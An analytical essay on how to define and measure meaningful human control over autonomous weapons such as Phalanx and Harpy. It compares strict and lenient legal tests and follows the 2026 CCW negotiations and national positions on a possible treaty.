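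A single score for control combines several quantities, and the result can depend on how they are combined. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* uses a weighted average in which time to intervene has an illustrative weight of only 0.10, so a state with no time to intervene could still score 0.90. Sahoo avoids this by using the lowest of six measures as the score, so a high value on one cannot offset a low one on another. When the score is below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they stop acting autonomously.

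Taking the minimum is the better rule, but the score still depends on how the designer scales each measure. One of the six measures falls from 1 to 0 as time passes since the operator and the agents last synchronised. If it reaches 0 at 15 minutes, a gap of 5 minutes scores 0.67 and the mission continues under closer watch. If it reaches 0 at 10 minutes, the same gap scores 0.5 and the restrictions begin. Sahoo illustrates the cut-offs with an invented scenario, which cannot show that control fails at those points.

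An average is also of little use for judging a particular strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that their original score cannot be used to judge a single past event, and they add two measures that can. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available one.

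In their example, a machine reports a signal, and its report alone would make it 72 per cent likely that a signal is present. The person's own observation points so strongly the other way that the combined probability is only 8 per cent. She rejects the report, but the machine was right. She supplied about 79 per cent of the information, and her decision was fully reasonable although it ended badly. A court would probably find it useful to separate how reasonable her decision was from how much she contributed and how it turned out.

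The score for reasonableness is harder to defend as a legal test. It equals *e* raised to the value of the chosen action minus the value of the best one. If the chosen action is worth 1 unit less than the best, the score is 0.37. If someone expresses the same values in units a tenth of the size, the gap becomes 10 and the score falls to 0.00005, although the decision is the same. Courts also require different degrees of certainty. As Douer and Meyer note, a civil claim generally needs a probability just above 50 per cent, while a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

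Civilian regulators face the same problem. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it, but it doesn't specify how often they must succeed. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not govern most weapons, but its oversight requirements closely resemble those for meaningful human control.

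*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has warned the overseer about automation bias. This takes little effort, but a system can pass even if its overseers never catch an error. The auditor can instead test whether overseers catch errors, but this takes much more effort and may have to be repeated for each setting. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing overseers when a checklist gives no clear result.

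In April 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and their international counterparts ISO and IEC were still developing standards on human oversight. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could present almost any oversight arrangement as compliant after the fact. Military rules are also open to interpretation, since the Pentagon's directive puts no number on the "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks.

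A fixed number would also give armies an incentive to raise their score without improving human control. A minimum override rate or human share would be the easiest to meet dishonestly, since operators could refuse a few strikes at random. A minimum share of planted errors stopped in time is harder to fake, provided that independent testers choose the errors and also count how many correct recommendations the operators refuse.

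Even that figure would work better as a minimum requirement than as proof of control. If operators in a realistic exercise cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones, a state should not be able to count their approval as a safeguard. A commander whose operators stop 90 per cent of the planted errors still has to judge whether missing the other 10 per cent is tolerable on the road where she plans to use the weapon.

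## Three weapons assessed on the same factors

A weapon that does badly on one factor of control may do well enough on the others, and the balance can change when the weapon is used elsewhere. Three weapons illustrate this: Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles; Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radars; and an attack drone that completes its strike after losing its communications link.

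The same questions apply to all three weapons. Can the operator stop an attack in time? Can people foresee the effects? How narrow are the limits on targets, area and duration? What does the operator know, and does she have time to judge? These questions overlap with the key elements of control that Eklund drew from the international debate in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Eklund also lists accountability, but that depends more on the armed force than on the weapon.

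### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that first went to sea in 1980. It can search for, evaluate, track and fire at a target, then check whether the target has been destroyed, all on its own, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021). Fast objects heading towards the ship trigger it. The gun is the ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's longer-range weapons. American warships have relied on it against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, the National Security Journal reports.

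The gun is effective out to about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in 5 seconds. According to Kunstmann (2025) in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, the navy created such weapons to respond automatically, faster than people can react. The crew's main decision is therefore when to turn on the automatic mode, though they can also switch it off or hold fire.

The current version can also fire at small boats, helicopters and drones. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, says the gun's control stations let operators identify targets by eye before it fires. A boat travelling at 20 metres per second takes 75 seconds to cover 1.5 kilometres, so the crew have time to look at it, which they would not have with a missile.

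### Harpy

Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, used to destroy air defences. It loiters over an area until it picks up signals that match its target profile, then dives on the radar sending them. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its Israeli manufacturer, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". The human role comes before launch. *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), a World Economic Forum summary of a survey of existing weapons, says that people set a loitering weapon's search time, area and category of target in advance.

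Harpy's search separates it from an ordinary anti-radar missile. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares it with HARM, an American missile that flies for about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles. Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles, and a newer version can search for up to nine hours. Unlike a crew firing HARM, which normally has a particular radar in mind, a crew launching Harpy may only expect that one will appear.

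If the crew of a mobile radar moves it once every two hours on average, at unpredictable times, the chance that it has moved since a weapon was launched is about 4 per cent after 4.5 minutes, 71 per cent after 2.5 hours and 99 per cent after nine hours. Harpy may still find a radar that has moved, but the people who launched the munition no longer know what is next to the radar.

### The answers side by side

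The drone example assumes that a pilot has marked a truck in the video and that jamming cuts the link 500 metres before impact, so the software steers for the last 20 seconds. The table assumes a setting that favours each weapon: open sea for Phalanx, and a front line with few civilians for the other two.

| Question | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Drone that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
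| Can the operator stop an attack in time? | She can switch the gun off, but has only seconds to stop a particular burst | No | Yes until the link fails, then no |
| Can people foresee the effects? | Mostly: it will hit something fast and close to the ship | Partly: it will probably hit a radar, but nobody knows which one or who will be nearby | Mostly, if the software keeps following the marked truck |
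| How narrow are the targets? | Narrow: few civilian objects behave like a missile | Narrow: radars whose signals match the profile | Very narrow: one truck that a person chose |
| How narrow are the area and duration? | About 1.5 km around the ship, for as long as the mode is on | Potentially a large area, for hours | 500 metres, for 20 seconds |
| What does the operator know? | What the ship's sensors show now | What scouts and other sources reported before launch | What the video showed until the link failed |
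| Is there time to judge? | Before turning on the mode, but hardly any for each missile | Before launch only | While flying the drone, but not at the end |

Nobody can do much about any of these attacks in the last seconds before impact. If control required a person to judge each strike at that point and be able to veto it, none of the three weapons would meet the requirement. But they differ greatly in how long before impact a person last made a judgement, and in how much could have changed since.

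Devitt makes this point with an archer, whose control over an arrow depends on her skill, how long the arrow is in the air and what the wind might do in that time. On the road in the earlier example, the chance that a civilian vehicle arrives is under 2 per cent in the drone's last 20 seconds, but more than 99 per cent during a 2.5-hour search.

Phalanx's crew may have turned on the automatic mode hours ago, which seems to count against the weapon by this measure, but they can keep that judgement up to date by watching the sea around the ship. A ferry that appears on the ship's radar 20 kilometres away, approaching at 10 metres per second, takes about 25 minutes to come within 5 kilometres. That gives the crew enough time to warn it or switch the gun off, although they could not assess a missile in 5 seconds.

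Nobody can do this for Harpy. Some loitering munitions allow people to monitor the surroundings with other surveillance, according to a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC (SIPRI, 2020). But if nobody can recall the munition, someone who sees a school bus pull up beside the radar cannot stop the attack.

### Where limits can replace supervision

According to SIPRI's study, a user may reasonably rely on limits set in advance when the target profile covers only objects that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles or warships, and the user is reasonably certain that this will not change during the operation. The study concludes that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable conditions.

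Phalanx at sea comes close to meeting this standard even without a useful human veto over each burst. An incoming missile doesn't surrender or turn into a civilian object, and little else is within range. The gun's magazine also sets a crude limit on its attacks. The U.S. Navy lists a capacity of 1,550 rounds and a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles, so the gun runs out after about 21 seconds of firing.

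Harpy could meet the standard on some missions. Suppose scouts have found a fixed military radar on an uninhabited island, and the munition searches only that island, and for only 15 minutes. The commander knows what it will find there and who is nearby, so a live veto would add little.

These limits remove much of Harpy's military value, though. While it is overhead, which can be for hours, enemy radar crews cannot safely switch on, and an army most needs a searching weapon when it doesn't know where the radars are. Harpy is therefore hardest to control on the missions where an army would most want it. An ordinary missile might do for the missions on which Harpy is easiest to control. Phalanx has no such conflict because a gun that defends a ship doesn't need to search a wide area.

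In Stockholm in January 2024, Bruun (2024, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*) asked 22 experts, including government lawyers and policy advisers, to assess hypothetical weapons. One was an anti-tank munition that could search 20 square kilometres for two hours with no link to an operator. Most would have tolerated it in an area free of civilians, mainly because a tank would remain a lawful target throughout the attack. Some would have allowed only large, stationary targets of high military value.

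The same reasoning would probably favour Harpy against a remote military radar, although a real Harpy can search for longer. The experts had reservations about the tank hunter, whose software was 85 per cent accurate in good conditions. Many considered that too low for any use.

Bruun found more generally that participants would accept unpredictability in one of three things (the software, the status of the target or the surroundings) if the rest of the mission was predictable. When more than one was unpredictable, most participants found this problematic or unacceptable. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it comes from a small group of mostly lawyers, whose governments might decide differently in a war.

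### The same gun in a crowded strait

In a busy strait, Phalanx has the same radar, software and ammunition, but the crew can foresee much less. Fishing boats, ferries and helicopters may be close to the ship, and some may approach quickly.

Stray rounds also matter more in the strait. The National Security Journal gives the projectiles a maximum range of 5.5 kilometres, almost four times the gun's effective range. A round could therefore land anywhere in a circle of about 95 square kilometres, while the gun is effective over only 7. If there is one civilian vessel per 1,000 square kilometres of open sea, the larger circle contains 0.1 vessels on average. With one per 20 square kilometres in the strait, it contains nearly five. Each burst goes in only one direction, so most of those vessels would be safe from it, but the crew cannot know beforehand which ones.

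On the open sea, crews can radio civilian ships and aircraft to stay away while an automatic defence is on, but in a strait, ships may have nowhere else to go. There, the crew could turn on the automatic mode only when they expect an attack, restrict it to objects moving at missile speed, and require a person to identify boats and helicopters. These limits would restore much of the control the crew had on the open sea. They would also increase the risk to the ship, because an enemy on a nearby shore can attack with little warning.

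Returning decisions to humans doesn't fully solve the problem either. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. People decided to fire, and the ship used missiles controlled through its Aegis combat system, not Phalanx. SIPRI cites the case as an example of operators trusting a system too little and disregarding relevant information from it. More time for each decision would help in a strait only if the crew used it to check what their instruments showed.

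Kunstmann notes that C-RAM, the army system whose operators hurriedly certify each target, is a land-based adaptation of Phalanx. People live around a base and friendly aircraft fly over it, so choosing in advance which directions the gun may fire in would probably protect more people than the operators' last-second check.

### Harpy and the drone over a town

Moving Harpy from an empty front to a town changes the risk, but tests of its accuracy would not measure that change. Harpy might recognise military radars equally well in both places, but it detects radio signals and not people, so it cannot distinguish a radar in a field from the same radar parked beside a clinic. A strike could therefore cause excessive harm to civilians even if every match were correct.

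An enemy can cause this by driving the radar into town during the search. Deliberately placing it beside a clinic would break the law, but the attacker would still have a duty to weigh the harm to patients. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) observes that when loitering munitions are used on land, it can be uncertain when and where they will strike, and many civilians may be present. It reports that many of these weapons therefore have an operator who must approve each strike.

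The drone's software could lose the marked truck and lock onto another vehicle. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of attacks. If a tenth of the other vehicles at the front are civilian, about 1 attack in 200 hits a civilian vehicle. In a town where 95 per cent of them are civilian, the figure is about 1 in 21. The pilot made the same choice in both places and the software is equally reliable, but a mistake in the town is nearly ten times as likely to hit a civilian vehicle.

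Software can also become less reliable in a busier place. In Bruun's exercise, the tank hunter's accuracy fell from 85 to 65 per cent in cluttered surroundings. If every error were a wrongful match, a search that encountered 2 civilian vehicles in the open would produce 0.3 wrongful matches on average, and one that encountered 20 in clutter would produce 7. Ten times as many civilian vehicles, combined with the lower accuracy, would result in about 23 times as many wrongful matches.

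The experts also assessed an improved version, with 95 per cent accuracy, for use between two villages. They still wanted much stricter controls wherever civilians might be present. They disagreed about whether to rule out using it in such places, and some would have accepted the risk for a target of very high military value.

### Where strict and lenient tests disagree

Amoroso and Tamburrini's test, which by default requires a person to choose each target, is stricter than Horowitz and Scharre's, which requires an informed decision about a tested weapon. The verdicts below are inferences from the two tests' conditions.

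| Weapon and setting | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against missiles, open sea | Passes | Passes: a veto is enough for defence against objects |
| Phalanx against missiles, crowded strait | Passes if the crew can keep track of the traffic | Doubtful: the surroundings are too unpredictable |
| Phalanx firing automatically at crewed boats | Passes only if the crew can rule out civilian boats | Fails: a person must approve the target |
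| Harpy, 15 minutes over an uninhabited island | Passes | Fails: nobody chooses or approves the target after launch |
| Harpy, several hours over a town | Fails | Fails |
| Drone, marked truck, front line | Passes | Probably passes: a person chose the truck |
| Drone, marked truck, town | Passes if the pilot has just checked the street | Doubtful: nobody can prevent a mistake after the link fails |

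Phalanx at sea passes both tests for different reasons. It passes the strict test because the crew has a veto, though they could hardly use it within 5 seconds. It would pass the lenient test because the sea is empty and the target profile is narrow, and these protect civilians far more than the veto does.

Phalanx is disputed when its target has people in it. When asked about the Royal Navy's Phalanx at a British hearing, the campaigner Verity Coyle said it should be banned "if it is targeting humans" (UK Defence Journal). A supporter of the gun could answer that it aims at the boat, not the crew. That distinction matters for a ban on target profiles that represent people, but the strict test ignores it, and it makes little difference to the people on board. In practice, Phalanx's operators could settle much of the dispute by using the camera and approving each target individually, since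 they have time to do so with boats.

The drone uses recent AI, while Harpy's maker claims more than 40 years of operational experience with the weapon. The drone still does better on the strict test because it only finishes an attack on a truck that a person picked. If it began searching for other targets after losing the link, it would fail the strict test everywhere, and the lenient one wherever the pilot didn't know what else was in the area.

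Harpy over the island is the hardest case. A human check before the strike would be unlikely to change anything, so a test meant only to prevent unlawful attacks gives little reason to forbid it. The strict test forbids it because states have not agreed on an exception. The ICRC takes a position in between. It would require a way for people to intervene or, where the design doesn't allow one, effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a backup that deactivates the weapon.

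The commander would also have to consider what other weapons are available. According to the defence publisher Janes, IAI later developed the Mini Harpy, which adds a camera and lets operators control the weapon until the last moment, including calling off the attack. The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may require an attacker to choose such a weapon where that is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. On the empty island, the choice would hardly matter to civilians, but near a town it could determine whether the attack was lawful. If jamming there also made the Mini Harpy's link useless, the commander would have to shorten the search and shrink the area, or not launch.

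## What governments have agreed and where they differ

On 4 September 2026 the CCW expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons (the 2026 elements). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, said 128 states supported the text. The group had met formally for 30 days over three years.

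The elements are not a treaty, and the group's mandate was to formulate them without deciding what kind of instrument they might become. The day before adoption, France reminded the other delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to a United Nations transcript. Parts of the text restate law that already binds states, but the rest will bind them only if governments write it into a binding agreement.

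### A definition based on capability

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record before the wording was adopted that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it is capable of doing. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

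This reading is wider than the ICRC's definition, which counts a ship's anti-missile gun, such as the Phalanx, as autonomous only when it runs in automatic mode. If a Phalanx crew identify a boat by camera and approve the burst themselves, paragraph 25 still covers the gun, because it can fire without them. The advantage is that an army can't avoid the rules by saying that it built an armed drone mainly for surveillance, or that it normally keeps a person in charge.

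Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, calls the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which limited the definition to parts that the weapon needed to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser, and Sari doubts In den Bosch's view that it means the same as the old one. If capability is enough, a distant sensor or an analysis program may count as part of a weapon because it might one day help to find a target. A state might then have to include it in a legal review.

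Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, and it could improve human control. Suppose a program at headquarters labels an ambulance a troop carrier, and a munition strikes it because of that label. Reviewers who examined only the munition would miss the cause. But if a network has 10 sensors, 3 analysis programs and 4 types of munition, and each attack uses one of each, it can carry out an attack in 120 ways, and reviewers are unlikely to test them all.

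### What changed between December and September

The December 2025 draft listed most of the factors of control. States and the chair revised it in the following months and again in the last week of talks. The table gives the date of each later version because the group agreed only on the text of 4 September.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" (adopted text) |
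| Limits on use | Types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | No reference to the number of attacks (proposal in the final week) |
| Predictability | People should understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects | Functions must be adequately predictable and reliable (July); people must be able to understand the use and effects (adopted text) |
| Testing | Testing should include realistic simulations | Testing in realistic and variable surroundings (July) |
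| Bias | States should reduce bias in data and automation bias | Safeguards on reliability and bias remain (3 September) |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall not make or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph deleted (3 September) |
| Legal review | States "should" review new weapons | States "must", with allowance for their differing obligations (4 September) |

The deleted paragraph on manufacture shows how consensus shaped the text. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, in den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Changing it to "should" would have risked weakening obligations that states already had, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject for possible negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this. Removing the paragraph was a reasonable way to avoid weakening those obligations,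 but the draft lost its clearest statement that some weapons should not be built at all.

Predictability was also disputed. The December draft did not use the word, but the July draft did, and the ICRC welcomed its requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September, Robert in den Bosch, evidently referring to the same paragraph, said that some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed legal terms. He kept them and added an explanation of what they required.

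Because it is hard to ensure that people understand a weapon, he also changed the draft to ensure only that they *can* understand it. An army could meet this requirement by producing a test report, even if nobody showed it to the commander. He described the requirement the same way when he presented the adopted report a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

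The demand for testing in variable surroundings is more useful. To meet the July wording, testers would have to try a munition in mud, snow and traffic as well as on a dry range, although it did not specify how many trials to run in each.

Under the December draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should teach operators and the responsible chain of command what a weapon can and cannot do in the expected circumstances, and provide interfaces that people can understand. They should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft does not specify whether a warning in the manual would be enough or an army would have to test its operators with planted errors.

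For deactivation, the December draft allowed either a timely means of stopping the weapon or a mechanism that destroys or disables it. In the final week, delegates discussed the much stronger idea that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". According to a United Nations transcript, Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

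That is a reason to exempt missile defence, but not a munition that spends an hour searching for a target. A rule could require a means of intervention whenever a person would have time to use it between launch and strike. But several states did not want a single rule for all weapons, even one with exceptions.

### Whether the listed measures are compulsory

The elements specify measures through which people exercise control, such as operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command. Human Rights Watch (2026) specifically recommended that states keep the paragraph containing these measures, because this chain of command ensures that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful.

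In the final week, states disagreed about whether an army would have to take all the measures. The ICRC considered every one necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. It said in the United Nations debate that the measures were already a minimum, set no maximum area or duration, and reflected what armed forces already do with existing weapons. Canada thought the measures depended on context, and did not regard them as existing obligations or as requirements that must all be met. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

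Suppose an army gives a munition a reliable one-hour timer but no limit on where it may search. The ICRC would consider a necessary measure missing. Under Canada's view, the army could argue that the timer was enough in the circumstances, for instance over a desert. That may be true of a particular desert, but a munition that can reach a town within the hour needs both limits.

The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also asked the chair to restore the number of attacks to the list. Other delegations may have thought that "scale of operation" already covered it. The ICRC answered that mentioning the number of attacks explicitly gave useful, concrete guidance. The omission would matter most for a reusable drone, since a commander could set its area and duration without deciding how many vehicles it might destroy.

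### The dispute over words

Campaigners want "meaningful human control", while American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The expert group's 2025 drafts combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the adopted text uses "control and human judgment". A side event in Geneva on 1 September 2026, during the final session, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

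The order of the words matters to governments because it may imply when a person must exercise control. Israel said in the United Nations debate that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, strongly suggests that a person must keep control while the weapon is operating. In Israel's view, people can instead exercise judgement when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it. That position is easier to defend if the text separates "judgement" from "control".

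Britain supported the change for a different reason. It argued that direct human action is only one kind of control, and that armed forces also control weapons through rules and technical limits. In its view, the judgement that puts the law into effect must remain human. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. A timer satisfies both concerns if a person has set it for the particular mission, but only Britain's if it has a factory setting that nobody has reconsidered.

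States had been arguing about indirect control for some time. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could exercise judgement before a system selected a target by itself. Canada answered in September 2026 that human judgement determines whether a situation needs direct or indirect control, and whether people apply it before or during the attack. Bangladesh accepted that control might be indirect but warned that it must not become remote or merely procedural.

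The ICRC's position falls between these views. It told the group that the law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself. The ICRC also shared New Zealand's concern that people must put their judgement into effect, not just decide that an attack would be lawful.

These readings give different results for the farmland search without a link. If control means being able to direct the weapon throughout its operation, the mission fails the requirement because the commander cannot direct the munition after launch. If it means control over effects, the mission fails because she cannot limit which vehicles the munition hits on roads that farmers and ambulances use, though she could change this by closing the roads or reducing the area. If the text requires only that she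 make a legal judgement before launch, the mission might pass if her judgement is honest and careful, even if she cannot act when the facts change.

The choice of adjective matters less when people can foresee nearly everything. A Harpy searching an uninhabited island for 15 minutes would satisfy the readings based on effects and judgement. The dispute is therefore mostly about longer searches in places where civilians live or travel. For those searches, the most useful thing a treaty could specify is what a commander must be able to do when she learns that her judgement at launch was wrong, and it could do so without settling on a single adjective.

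Panama argued for keeping "control" because investigators must be able to establish who is legally responsible if an attack breaks the law. A record of the judgement made at launch can help identify that person, but it may also show that they knew too little to be fairly blamed.

### What the American directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple mine-like device and an advanced drone can therefore fall into the same class.

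Several of its requirements match the factors of control:

- commanders and operators must have training and procedures that help them understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions;
- trained operators must find the interface readily understandable;
- testers must examine both hardware and software;
- an attack must stay within the time and area that its users intended, or the weapon must stop or ask for further instructions;
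- senior officials must generally approve a weapon that selects its own targets before formal development and again before the armed forces field it.

Because "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the mission, the directive can cover both a ship's gun and a loitering munition, but two reviewers can also read it differently. One may think that judgement at launch is appropriate for the farmland munition, while the other may want a link. Reviewers settle this case by case, so the directive's strictness depends largely on who holds the senior posts.

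The current version dates from 25 January 2023. Sari (2026), in a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites it, which suggests that the department had not replaced it when he wrote. He also notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves for the operator.

A department can change its own policy without the agreement of any other government. The 2023 revision, for example, dropped the rules on lost links and on keeping people beside some defensive weapons. States that want a treaty see this as a reason for one, since other governments could hold the United States to its text. A planner may see this flexibility as an advantage when technology or tactics change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

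### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon they are studying, developing, acquiring or adopting, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. In the final week of talks, Mexico said such reviews were necessary to identify problems in advance and set the conditions for lawful use, according to a United Nations transcript.

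A reviewer would check whether any treaty bans this kind of weapon, then whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. The reviewer could reject the weapon or approve it with operating limits. If it were approved, the commander would still have to judge whether each attack was lawful.

The timing of the review matters too. According to UNODA, a SIPRI report presented to the expert group in March 2026 treats procurement as the stage when armed forces specify how people will interact with a weapon, carry out legal reviews and check the supplier's assurances. If an army buys a munition whose screen shows no image of the roof, a lawyer who reviews it afterwards can ask for a restriction on its use but will struggle to get the screen replaced. Writing the operator's needs into the contract is cheaper than changing the equipment later.

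Software makes it unclear when a state has to repeat the review. The December draft called for a new review after modifications with a "significant" effect on target identification, selection or engagement, or on the weapon's expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because it could permit too much. On 3 September the chair introduced "material" throughout the draft because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous.

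The new word does not remove the difficulty. Suppose that after an update, a munition wrongly identifies 8 per cent of ambulances as targets, up from 1 per cent, while the rate for other civilian vehicles stays at 1 per cent. If ambulances make up 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles in the trials, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.07 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the overall rate would call the change immaterial, although the munition would now attack eight times as many of the ambulances it encounters. She needs separate results for each kind of protected object to judge whether the change matters.

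Another weakness of reviews, which better wording would not fix, is that each state reviews its own weapons. The December draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily but allowed for national security and commercial secrets. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye, which like the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted the paragraph on reviews only to the extent of its own obligations. Two states could therefore review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without publishing them.

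### Positions on a binding treaty

Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with the law. It told a preparatory meeting for the November conference that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. Russia also repeated that existing law is sufficient and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm attacks cause, according to the United Nations transcript.

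A weapon that recognises only military radars may indeed do less damage than an unguided barrage at the same site. That is a reason to allow some autonomous weapons, but it does not show that each state should decide alone how much human control such weapons need. Austria argued at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law, and Russia's approach carries that risk.

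In September, the United States viewed the text more favourably than its later opposition to a treaty mandate might suggest. The US delegate thought the chair had balanced bans and regulation well and had produced a robust enough basis for further discussion. The delegate saw the main remaining task as stating legal principles accurately and clearly marking anything that was not a legal principle. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate also reminded the meeting that states belong to different treaties and hold different views of the law. This is a fair drafting concern, but marking the distinction also allows a state to accept a measure as good practice while denying that it is an obligation.

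Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements were a technical reference and created no new duties. It does not want them to be a step towards a binding instrument. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted states to agree by consensus on what the group should do next, but at the preparatory meeting it did not say what result it preferred.

Support for a treaty grew during the talks. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 states backed the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the middle of the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally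 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These counts measure slightly different things, so they are not strictly comparable.

Austria had accepted the 2026 elements although they fell well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but thought that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. Like Austria, the ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027, but it also sought to add limits on targets and a ban on weapons that target people. Both thought an imperfect text was worth accepting because they expected to strengthen it later.

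### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October, states had two proposed timetables for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would be a protocol, a binding addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), like the 1996 rules on landmines. Seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject at the conference, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October.

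The convention's member states take such decisions by consensus, so even a large majority cannot overrule a state that keeps objecting. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the five-day conference. By the time the talks ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November, it had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

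States kept Schialer's end date of 2028 for the work but dropped his draft protocol. They left it to the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The instrument could still become a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, and states that oppose a treaty can withhold their consent at each step.

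Campaigners reacted angrily. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called the result "an empty agreement". Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. "Empty" seems too strong, since the group can still build on the elements that states adopted in September. But the new mandate gives opponents little reason to hurry, and armies can field many new weapons in two years.

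States that want a treaty could take the subject to another forum, such as the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty written by willing states could set a clear standard for how much control is enough, as the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did for those weapons. It would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and both have reasons to stay out. A protocol agreed by consensus would need their consent, which they could use to weaken every limit in it.
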